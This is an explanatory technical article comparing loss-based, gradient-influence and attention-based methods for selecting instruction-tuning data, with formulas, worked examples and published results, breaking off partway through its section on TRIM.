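# Selecting Fine-Tuning Data by a Model's Internal Signals: Attention-Based and Influence-Based Methods Compared

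## What data selection for fine-tuning is, and which scores count as internal

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a comparatively small set of examples so that it does a task or follows instructions better. Before fine-tuning, developers do data selection, which means choosing the examples to train on from a large collection. The choice matters because some examples are much more useful than others. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, often got better results by training on 5% of a mixed instruction collection than on all of it.

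Most selection methods score each example and choose examples by score. Some scores depend only on the model's output, meaning the probability it gives to an example's response. Others depend on quantities inside the model, mainly gradients, attention and hidden states. The distinction is useful but less sharp than it sounds, and a fair comparison has to start from what each score computes.

### Supervised fine-tuning and its loss

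A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual two stages of training. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token using massive amounts of text, and fine-tuning then adapts the model with small curated datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with the desired output. This is called instruction tuning when the inputs are instructions in ordinary language, such as "Translate 'good morning' into French".

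Let $x$ be the instruction and $y$ the response, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens:

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is about 0.77. If the model gave every token probability 1, the loss would be zero. Some papers add up the token losses instead of averaging them, which makes long responses look harder.

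### The selection problem

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, give a clean formal statement. There is a candidate pool $D$ of $N$ instruction-response examples, a target task whose examples follow a distribution $P$, and a budget of $B$ examples. Write $\theta_S$ for the parameters after fine-tuning on a subset $S$, and $R(S)$ for the expected loss of the resulting model on the target task. The aim is the subset for which that expected loss is lowest:

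$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = B} R(S), \qquad R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim P}\left[\ell(\theta_S; x, y)\right]$$

Nobody can compute that expectation, since it runs over target examples that the developer does not have. What the developer may have is a query set $Q$, a few examples $q_1, \dots, q_M$ of the target task, kept apart from the test set. The practical objective puts their average loss in place of the expectation:

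$$\hat{S} = \arg\min_{S \subseteq D,\ |S| = B} \hat{R}(S), \qquad \hat{R}(S) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\theta_S; q_j)$$

Xia and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples, or some 13,500. Their query set for MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, had 285 examples, five per subject. For TyDiQA, which tests question answering in nine languages, they used nine examples to represent a test set of 1,713 questions. Later work uses much larger pools. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected from up to 5.8 million examples, with query sets of tens to hundreds.

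The objective also substitutes loss for downstream accuracy, the score on the target task's test, which is what developers usually care about. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, avoid this by defining the objective as test performance, but that is even harder to estimate in advance.

Either way, the problem can't be solved exactly in practice. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 examples out of 100, and evaluating each one requires fine-tuning a model on it. For 13,500 examples out of 270,000, the number of subsets has more than 23,000 digits. Nayak and colleagues call the optimization "impractical and combinatorially expensive".

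So methods estimate how useful each example would be on its own, then fill the budget based on those scores. According to Yin and Rush, this assumes that performance never falls as the training set grows, that each further example adds no more than it would have added earlier, and that the query examples come from the same distribution as the test data. The first assumption conflicts with the field's own results, in which a 5% subset can beat the full pool. Scoring examples individually also ignores how they interact. Two near-duplicates get nearly the same score, so a method that never rescores can select both.

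### Selection with and without a query set

Selection is targeted when the developer has a query set. The developer wants a model that is good at a particular task, and a candidate's value depends on that task. An arithmetic exercise may be very useful when the queries are word problems but of little use when they are questions about Finnish texts.

Without a target task, the developer has a single dataset and wants a smaller version that trains an equally good or better model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Quantity to Quality* with Alpaca, a set of 52,002 machine-written instruction examples. *T-SHIRT* (2025) describes selection in general as a policy that takes a dataset and a size and returns a subset of that size. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) aims for the strongest overall instruction-following ability and names no target task. Scores in this setting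 have to rest on a general idea of what makes an example useful, very often its difficulty.

This division does not match the one between internal and loss-based scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), for example, scores examples by their gradients within Alpaca alone. The division does affect the form of the output. Ivison and colleagues note that some methods return one score per candidate, while others return one for each pair of query and candidate. With 285 queries and 270,000 candidates, a pairwise method produces about 77 million scores, which a further step must use to choose one subset.

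### What there is to read inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The description below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and updates that vector in a series of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and it reflects the context as well as the token. For example, the word "bank" enters the model with the same vector in "the river bank" and "the savings bank", but a few layers later its hidden states in the two phrases differ.

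Attention heads are the components that bring in the context. Each layer has several. At every position, a head combines information from that position and earlier ones and adds the result to the current hidden state. The attention weight is the share that each position gets in this mixture. For a head with learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and dimension $d_h$, the weights at position $i$ are

$$a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{x_i W_Q \,(X_{\le i} W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

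where $x_i$ is the incoming hidden state at position $i$ and $X_{\le i}$ stacks the hidden states up to that position. The softmax function converts any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", a head at the word "is" might put 0.7 of its weight on "France", 0.2 on "capital" and 0.1 on everything else. A large weight does not guarantee a large effect, however. The head multiplies the weight by a vector, and if that vector is short, little information moves. This is a standing difficulty for any score that takes attention weights at face value.

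After the last layer, another matrix converts the final hidden state into one number for each vocabulary token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into output probabilities. The computation from input to probabilities is called a forward pass.

An example's gradient describes how the loss on that example would change if the model's parameters changed slightly. It has one entry per parameter, and if the entry for some parameter is 2, raising that parameter by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient, so the gradient describes what a small training step on that example would do to the model. If two examples have gradients that point in similar directions, a small step on one should also lower the loss on the other. Influence scores use this relationship. Computing a full gradient takes a forward pass and a backward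 pass through the network, which together require roughly three times the compute of a forward pass alone, according to Yin and Rush.

### The main loss-based scores

A loss-based score needs only the output probabilities. Perplexity is the simplest. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, a study of pretraining data, define it as the exponential of the average token loss. For a response in fine-tuning this gives

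$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(\ell(\theta; x, y)\right)$$

The three-token response above has a perplexity of about 2.15, as if the model were choosing among slightly more than two equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is the exponential of average loss, so ranking by either gives the same order. Which end of the ranking to keep is an open question. A low value may mean that the model has nothing left to learn from the example, and a high one may mean that the example is garbled. Ivison and colleagues therefore tried both the highest-loss examples and those in the middle. Perplexity does not need a query set but can use one. Yin and Rush, for example, first fine-tune a model on the query examples and then use it to compute perplexity.

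A response can also have a high loss for reasons unrelated to the instruction, such as rare names. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) tries to remove that part. Li and colleagues compute the loss of the response twice, with the instruction in front of it and without, and divide:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(x, y) = \frac{\ell(y \mid x)}{\ell(y)}$$

A low value means the instruction makes the response much easier to predict. A value near 1 means it barely helps, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has trouble following the instruction. They keep examples with high values below 1 and discard those above 1, because there the instruction makes the response harder to predict and probably does not belong with it. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) still applies this cut-off, to training data for Verilog, a language for describing hardware.

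The literature defines IFD in two ways. The original is a quotient of losses, while *Superfiltering* (2024), *T-SHIRT* and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* use a ratio of perplexities. That ratio equals $\exp(\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y))$, so it depends on the difference between the two losses, and the two versions can rank examples differently. Suppose the instruction lowers the loss from 2.0 to 1.0 on one example and from 0.5 to 0.2 on another. The original scores are 0.50 and 0.40, which ranks the first example higher, but the perplexity scores are 0.37 and 0.74, which ranks the second higher. The two versions always agree only on whether a score is above or below 1, so anyone comparing published IFD results should check which formula they use.

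EL2N, short for "error L2-norm", measures the size of the output error. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced it for image classifiers, and Marion and colleagues carried it over to text by averaging over tokens:

$$\mathrm{EL2N}(x, y) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\lVert p_l - e_{y_l} \right\rVert_2$$

Here $p_l$ is the vector of output probabilities at token $l$, and $e_{y_l}$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. With a vocabulary of three and probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the first being correct, the error $p_l - e_{y_l}$ is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ and its length is 0.37. If the model had put the whole remaining 0.3 on one wrong token, the length would rise to 0.42 but the loss would be the same. EL2N therefore depends on how the error is spread across the wrong tokens, while the loss does not. Paul and colleagues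 averaged EL2N over ten training runs because a single network gave a less reliable ranking.

S2L, short for "small to large", replaces the single number with a curve. Yang, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, fine-tune a small model, with as few as 70 million parameters, and record each example's loss at several moments $t_1, \dots, t_T$ of that training:

$$\mathbf{L}_i = \left[\ell_i(\phi^{(t_1)}), \dots, \ell_i(\phi^{(t_T)})\right]$$

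where $\phi^{(t)}$ are the small model's parameters at time $t$. A clustering algorithm then groups examples with similar curves, and the method draws equally many at random from each group, starting with the smallest. If a group is too small to fill its share, all of it goes in and the larger groups make up the rest. With a budget of 100 and groups of 10, 60 and 200, the subset gets 10, 45 and 45. No example counts as better than another here. The loss curves serve to spread the budget over different kinds of example.

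### Where the border blurs

Paul and colleagues arrived at EL2N by way of the gradient. Their first score, GraNd, is the expected length of an example's gradient over training runs. For a classifier, the gradient of the loss is

$$g = \sum_k (p_k - y_k)\, \nabla_\theta f_k$$

where $f_k$ is the logit for class $k$, $p_k$ its probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If the vectors $\nabla_\theta f_k$ are roughly at right angles to one another and of similar length, across classes and examples, then the length of $g$ is proportional to the length of $p - y$, which is EL2N. In their image experiments the approximation became accurate after a few epochs (passes through the training data). Those experiments involved at most 100 classes, and the conditions need not hold for a language model with tens of thousands of tokens. Still, a score that needs nothing but output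 probabilities began life as an estimate of an internal signal.

A gradient score does not always need a backward pass. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses only the gradient of the last matrix, the one that produces the logits. For each response token, this gradient is the output error $p_l - e_{y_l}$ multiplied by the hidden state $h_l$, and both are available after a forward pass. For a one-token response, the gradient's norm is exactly the EL2N error times the norm of the hidden state.

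Yang and colleagues prove that examples with similar loss curves on the small model have similar gradients on the large one, provided that the curvature of the loss is bounded and the two models' loss curves resemble each other. The guarantee is limited because its bound includes a curvature term that remains even when the loss curves are identical.

The final step in computing scores that disable attention heads uses only losses. *AIR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies retrieval heads, which copy needed tokens from earlier in the text, and forces their attention weights to be equal at all positions. The score is the relative rise in loss, $(\ell_{\text{disabled}} - \ell_{\text{intact}})/\ell_{\text{intact}}$. *AttentionInfluence* (Hua, Wu and colleagues, 2025) had already applied the same formula to pretraining data. Like IFD, this score compares two losses on the same text, but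 it changes the model instead of removing the instruction.

*Data Whisperer* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) scores examples using both the model's answers and its attention. It places examples from the pool in the prompt as demonstrations, measures how well the model then answers other questions from the same dataset, and multiplies that score by an attention weight.

Other methods are internal under any definition. *TRIM* (Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights to identify important tokens and compares hidden states on those tokens. RDS+, from Ivison and colleagues, compares averaged hidden states of candidates and queries.

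Published classifications do not settle which scores count as internal. Schmidt and colleagues sort methods into early pruning metrics, training dynamics, gradient influence, and a mixed group for difficulty, balance and quality. Yin and Rush sort by computing cost. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) lists "model-internal signals" separately from gradients, though a gradient is about as internal as an attention weight. A more practical test is whether the score can be computed from output probabilities alone. Perplexity, IFD and EL2N can be, and so can S2L, given the small model's outputs during its training. The head-disabling score cannot, although its formula may suggest otherwise, because computing it requires changing heads inside the model. The table applies this test, and its column on backward passes excludes any training done before scoring.

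| Family | What enters the score | Backward pass per candidate? | Query set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss-based** | | | |
| Perplexity, IFD, EL2N | Output probabilities | No | Usually not |
| Loss curves (S2L) | A small model's losses during training | No | No |
| **Internal** | | | |
| Gradient length (GraNd) | Gradient of the candidate | Yes | No |
| Gradient influence (LESS) | Gradients of candidate and query | Yes, unless limited to the output layer | Yes |
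| Hidden-state similarity (RDS+) | Hidden states of candidate and query | No | Yes |
| Attention-guided matching (TRIM) | Attention weights and hidden states | No | Yes, though a variant does without |
| Attention-weighted answer quality (Data Whisperer) | Generated answers and attention weights | No | No, questions come from the pool |
| Head disabling (AIR, AttentionInfluence) | Losses with heads intact and disabled | No | No |

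## Scoring examples by gradient influence

An influence score estimates how much training on a candidate would change the model's loss on the query set. Measuring that change directly would require training on each candidate separately and evaluating the result. For the pool that Xia and colleagues used, that would mean 270,000 training runs. Gradients let a developer estimate the change without those runs. The estimate is easy to derive for one small training step, and most of the disagreement is about how well it holds beyond that step.

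### The effect of one training step

Let $\theta$ be the current parameters, $z$ a candidate and $q$ a query example, with gradients $g_z = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; z)$ and $g_q = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; q)$. Plain gradient descent trains on $z$ by moving the parameters a short way against its gradient:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, g_z$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Over a short enough distance the query loss is close to a straight-line function of the parameters, so a first-order Taylor expansion describes it well:

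$$\ell(\theta'; q) \approx \ell(\theta; q) + g_q^\top(\theta' - \theta)$$

Putting the update into this expression gives the basic influence score:

$$\ell(\theta'; q) - \ell(\theta; q) \approx -\eta\, g_q^\top g_z$$

The inner product $g_q^\top g_z$ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01, the query gradient is (1, 0) and candidate A's gradient is (3, 4). The inner product is 3, so a step on A should lower the query loss by about 0.03. A candidate with gradient (−2, 1) has an inner product of −2, so a step on it should raise the query loss by about 0.02.

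The expansion leaves out a term that shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked how much this matters for a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They compared the predicted and actual loss changes at individual training steps for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. This suggests that the omitted term matters little over a single step, although the network had only 240,000 parameters.

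In practice, each step uses a batch of examples and follows their average gradient. To first order, each example in a batch of size $b$ contributes $1/b$ of the effect it would have had alone. Dividing all scores by $b$ does not change their ranking, so the selection method can treat the batch size as 1.

### TracIn: adding up the steps

Garima and colleagues extended the one-step score to a whole training run and called the result TracIn. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up how much the query loss falls each time the model trains on $z$. If each step uses one example, the sum of these totals over all training examples equals the fall in query loss between the start and end of training.

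Recording every step is impractical, so the usable version replaces each fall with its first-order estimate and computes that estimate only at $k$ checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i; q)^\top \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i; z)$$

Suppose the inner products at three checkpoints are 3, 1 and −0.5, with learning rates of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.005. The score is 0.03 + 0.01 − 0.0025, or 0.0375.

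Data selection has to score examples the model has not trained on. For these examples, the formula approximates the influence each would have had if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint.

The choice of checkpoints affects the result. In an image classifier, Garima and colleagues found that an early checkpoint was better at exposing mislabelled deer and frogs and a later one was better for trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. Checkpoints saved after the loss has flattened add little because their gradients are tiny. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a 2022 survey, describes the ideal version's assumptions of one example per step and plain gradient descent as unrealistic. Another survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), says that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

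### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

The classical influence function comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. It concerns the end of training instead of the steps along the way. Suppose the parameters $\hat\theta$ minimize the average loss on $n$ training examples, and that example $z$ then receives a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves, and the query loss moves with it:

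$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1} g_z, \qquad \frac{d\,\ell(\hat\theta; q)}{d\epsilon} = -g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

If the second expression is negative, extra weight on $z$ lowers the query loss. Removing $z$ is equivalent to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula also estimates the effect of deleting the example and retraining.

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If $H$ were the identity matrix, only the inner product from the one-step score would remain. Otherwise, $H$ accounts for what Koh and Liang describe as the "resistance" of the other training examples. Moving the parameters in a sharply curved direction quickly raises the loss on those examples, so the minimum moves less in that direction.

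Adjusting for the curvature of the training loss can reverse a ranking. Suppose the query gradient is (1, 1), candidate C's gradient is (2, 0) and candidate D's is (0, 1). The plain inner product scores C at 2 and D at 1. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, with no interaction between them, dividing each parameter's term by its curvature changes the scores to 0.2 for C and 1 for D.

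Koh and Liang tested a simple classifier that separated handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful when they left out the Hessian, but many of those images turned out to be harmful when they included it.

The derivation assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. A large network's loss is not strictly convex, since many parameter settings can fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the Hessian is then singular or indefinite, which means that the loss is flat or curves downward in some directions. In that case, the classical formula no longer has its intended meaning.

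The usual fix is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature under the standard language-model loss. Adding a small positive number $\lambda$ to the diagonal, called damping, then makes the matrix invertible.

Selecting data before fine-tuning raises another difficulty because the model may be far from any minimum of the loss on the pool. To save compute, *ZOIF* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies a Hessian-based score directly to the pretrained model, without a warmup. It presents the score only as a local proxy, which regains the classical interpretation, with damping, when the gradient of the average loss on the reference data is zero.

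### LESS step by step

LESS (Low-rank gradiEnt Similarity Search) keeps TracIn's sum over checkpoints and leaves out the Hessian. It adapts the score to how developers fine-tune language models.

TracIn needs checkpoints from a training run, but a developer can't start the final run until the data has been chosen. Xia and colleagues therefore begin with a warmup run, in which they train on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. They use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small added matrices. For Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, this reduces the gradient to less than 2% of the model's size.

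The warmup accounts for most of the benefit. Selection with gradients from the pretrained model gave an average accuracy of 46.2 over three benchmarks, barely above the 46.0 of random selection. With the warmup, it gave 49.3. This comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the warmup, because the version without it also could not use the optimizer correction.

That correction is the next step. Developers usually fine-tune with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients ($m$) and of their squares ($v$). Adam divides by the square root of the squared average, so a parameter whose gradients are usually around 10 and another whose gradients are around 0.1 may move by similar amounts. A training step on $z$ therefore does not simply follow $g_z$. LESS replaces the candidate's gradient with the update that Adam would make:

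$$\Gamma(z) = \frac{m'}{\sqrt{v' + \varepsilon}}, \qquad m' = \frac{\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\, g_z}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad v' = \frac{\beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\, g_z^2}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

All operations here apply entry by entry. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly the averages change, $t$ counts the steps, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The values of $m$ and $v$ come from the warmup run. The method uses the ordinary gradient for the query, because the aim is to predict the query's loss, not to train on it.

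This correction improves results modestly. In a test that used the whole pool for the warmup, selection with the Adam update averaged 50.5, compared with 49.7 for the plain gradient. The plain gradient was slightly better on TyDiQA.

LESS then compresses the vectors, because even 2% of seven billion parameters is 140 million, and storing vectors of around that length for 270,000 candidates at four checkpoints is impractical. It multiplies each vector by a fixed random matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1, which leaves 8,192 numbers. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma implies that such projections approximately preserve inner products, apart from a common scale factor, if enough dimensions remain. Stronger compression reduced accuracy only gradually, from an average of 49.7 with 8,192 dimensions to 48.4 with 1,024, in a single run per setting. Variants that need less compute, such as LESSER from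 Zhang and colleagues, avoid the full gradients altogether.

The last step compares candidates with queries. LESS groups the query examples by subtask, such as the languages in TyDiQA or the subjects in MMLU, and averages their gradients within each subtask. The score of a candidate is

$$s(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{4} \bar\eta_i \cos\left(\bar g_j^{(i)},\ \Gamma^{(i)}(z)\right)$$

where $\bar g_j^{(i)}$ is the average gradient of subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that epoch. TyDiQA has one query per language, so the maximum there is over individual queries. For MMLU it is over 57 averages of five queries each.

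Taking the maximum favors candidates that score high for a single language. A candidate that scores 0.3 for Finnish and zero for the other eight languages ranks above one that scores 0.1 for all nine, even though its average is a third as high. LESS selects the top 5% by maximum score, but other selection rules can use the same gradients.

### Why LESS uses the cosine

The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of both vectors, so it depends only on the angle between them. Choosing between the cosine and the inner product can change which example gets selected. In a simplified case that uses plain gradients instead of Adam updates, the query gradient is again (1, 0), candidate A is (3, 4), and candidate B is (0.9, 0.1).

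| Candidate | Gradient | Length | Inner product with query | Cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The inner product ranks A higher, and the cosine ranks B higher. Strictly by the Taylor derivation, A is the better choice because, at the same learning rate, one step on A lowers the query loss more than three times as much as one step on B. But A's gradient is long, and most of it points in a direction irrelevant to the query. The cosine compares steps of equal length. If both steps had length 0.01, A would lower the query loss by 0.006 and B by 0.0099.

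Xia and colleagues adopted cosine similarity because gradient length in instruction tuning depends heavily on response length. The loss is an average over tokens, and the gradients of different tokens partly cancel, so short responses tend to have long gradients. Selection by inner product therefore favored short examples, which hurt the results. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, inner product gave an accuracy of 37.4, compared with 38.9 for random selection and 41.5 for cosine similarity.

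Outliers are another reason to normalize. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that outliers with very large gradients receive inflated influence scores. Garima and colleagues also found that examples their models misclassified had such large gradients that they appeared among the strongest influences on many different test examples. The researchers filtered these examples out to see clearer patterns.

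With normalized gradients, the score no longer estimates the change in loss from an ordinary gradient step, and it discards any useful information in the gradient's length. The argument for normalizing is mainly empirical.

### The original LESS results

The 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old. The table gives accuracy before fine-tuning and after training on a random 5% of the pool, on the 5% that LESS selected, and on the full pool.

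| Model | Benchmark | Before | Random 5% | LESS 5% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 45.6 | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| | TyDiQA | 46.4 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| | BBH | 38.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Llama-2-13B | MMLU | 55.3 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| | TyDiQA | 53.1 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| | BBH | 46.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 62.4 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
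| | TyDiQA | 49.6 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| | BBH | 54.9 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat training on the full pool in five. On MMLU, however, the two stronger models did best with no fine-tuning. A good ranking cannot help much if few examples in the pool would improve the model on the target task.

The selected examples suggest that gradients capture more than topic or wording. For a Bengali question about a passage, a keyword search and a comparison of hidden states both returned Bengali examples of other tasks (filling in a missing word and classifying hate speech). LESS returned an English example of the same task, answering a question from a passage, though this is only one hand-picked case. Nayak and colleagues later found that LESS gradients predict query loss more reliably than they predict accuracy.

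### How far the estimate holds

The derivation covers a single step, but a fine-tuning run has many. Adding up one-step effects also ignores interactions between examples, including near-duplicates, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge. Basu, You and Feizi make the same point about influence functions in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019). Removing a whole group of examples can change the parameters so much that a first-order estimate becomes inaccurate. Their second-order correction improved the estimates for linear models.

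Redundancy also occurs in practice. *Learn Less, Evolve More* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the examples with the highest influence scores had very similar gradients and formed the least diverse subset it compared. A selection rule can combine the scores with a penalty for similarity among the chosen examples, as the paper does using the same gradients. This deals with near-duplicates, but not with every way examples might interact.

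Distance from a minimum is a problem for influence functions in particular. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reported fairly accurate estimates for small, shallow image networks but often erroneous ones for deep and wide networks such as ResNet-50. Damping does not always help. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the most negative curvature was about −5 and the damping was about 0.0001, too small to offset it.

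In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the fragility experiments and questioned the procedures for validating influence estimates. The standard test removes an example, retrains the model and compares the actual change in loss with the predicted one.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three differences between retraining and what the formula computes. Retraining starts from scratch, whereas the formula starts from the trained model. The formula also includes damping, which keeps the parameters close to where they were. And if the original training stopped early, retraining may change the model because it trains for longer. Errors in the approximation itself were at least ten times smaller for most networks.

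Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate what they call the proximal Bregman response function. This function describes how the model would change if it adjusted to one example while staying close to its current parameters and predictions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this interpretation for language models.

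The reply convincingly defends influence functions, but it helps data selection less, since fine-tuning on thousands of new examples is meant to change the model's predictions, possibly by a lot. TracIn and LESS avoid the problem more directly because the Taylor expansion does not require the model to be at a minimum.

They do not avoid the third difficulty, which is that gradients change during training. TracIn adds up the effects of separate steps, but an extra step on one example also changes the starting point of every later step. Schioppa and colleagues derive the term that this leaves out. Let $\delta_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change as $z$ receives more weight. After $T$ steps of gradient descent,

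$$\delta_T = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; z) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t H_t\, \delta_t$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the training loss at step $t$. TracIn contains only the sum of gradients. The sum with the Hessian carries earlier changes forward, and it can make two nearly identical training runs drift apart. In their experiments the predictions became less accurate as training went on, even without any randomness in the training. They conclude that influence estimates are valid for a limited number of fine-tuning steps. Within that limit the estimates were useful: a few steps on influential examples successfully corrected individual wrong predictions.

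Because gradients change during training, LESS uses several checkpoints. Its average accuracy was 49.3 with four checkpoints and 47.8 with one. Xia and colleagues suspect that gradients change much more at the start of instruction tuning than later, since a longer warmup brought only small gains. However, all four checkpoints come from training on random examples, so their gradients may differ from those that arise during training on the selected examples.

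Another answer is to recompute the scores periodically. *ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared LESS with Dynamic, an earlier method that selects a new 5% of the pool at the start of each epoch. On Llama-2-7B, Dynamic averaged 38.0 over four benchmarks, against 36.3 for LESS and 32.5 for random selection.

This supports rescoring, but not conclusively. Nearly two thirds of the gain over LESS came from TyDiQA, where accuracy rose from 53.2 to 57.6, while the result on the arithmetic test GSM8K hardly changed (27.5 against 27.3). Dynamic can also expose the model to up to four times as many different examples over four epochs, so fresher scores may not be the only cause of the gain. Each round of scoring also requires new gradients, which take the most computation.

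### Gradient norm is a different quantity

GraNd, the gradient-norm score of Paul and colleagues, uses no query at all. For an example $z$ at training time $t$ it is

$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t; z) \right\rVert_2\right]$$

where the expectation is over training runs, so a single run gives only one sample of it. The score measures how large an update the example would cause under plain gradient descent, whatever the update's direction.

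In the earlier example, A has a gradient norm of 5 and B has a norm of 0.91, so GraNd ranks A first for every target task. A candidate with gradient (−3, −4) would also have a norm of 5, but a step on it would raise the query loss by as much as a step on A would lower it. The norm does limit the size of an example's effect, because the inner product of two gradients cannot exceed the product of their lengths. An example with a tiny gradient therefore cannot have much immediate effect on any query, while one with a large gradient may help, do harm or make no difference.

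A large gradient norm may indicate a bad example. If the candidate and the query are the same example, the inner product of their gradients is the squared gradient norm, and TracIn becomes a weighted sum of squared norms over checkpoints. Garima and colleagues used this "self-influence" to look for mislabelled images. They gave 10% of the images in a dataset wrong labels, trained a classifier and ranked the images by self-influence, using only the last layer's gradients. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrongly labelled images. A developer who selected that top 20% as training data would have kept most of the errors.

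Response length is a further problem with instruction data. When the loss averages over tokens, short responses tend to have larger gradients, so ranking by gradient norm tends to favor them even if they are no more useful.

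## Scoring examples by where the model's attention goes

Attention weights usually take less compute to obtain than gradients because an ordinary forward pass already produces them. However, their connection to training is weaker. Influence scores are derived from an estimate of how a training step changes the query loss, and attention-based scores have no comparable derivation. If the model attends sharply to a few words in a candidate example, the example could be useful, useless or harmful as training data.

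Methods that measure attention therefore combine it with another signal. TRIM adds hidden states, while Data Whisperer and P2D add the quality of the model's answers. All three leave the attention heads intact, unlike AIR, which disables some of them.

### TRIM: weighting tokens by attention

Like LESS, TRIM (Token Relevance via Interpretable Multi-layer Attention) begins with a warmup on a random 5% of the pool. Nagaraj and colleagues then run the resulting scoring model on the query set and compute two kinds of saliency for every token.

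Row saliency measures how sharply a token focuses its own attention. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in one head, and let $n_i$ be the number of positions that $i$ can attend to. The row saliency is one minus the normalized entropy of these weights:

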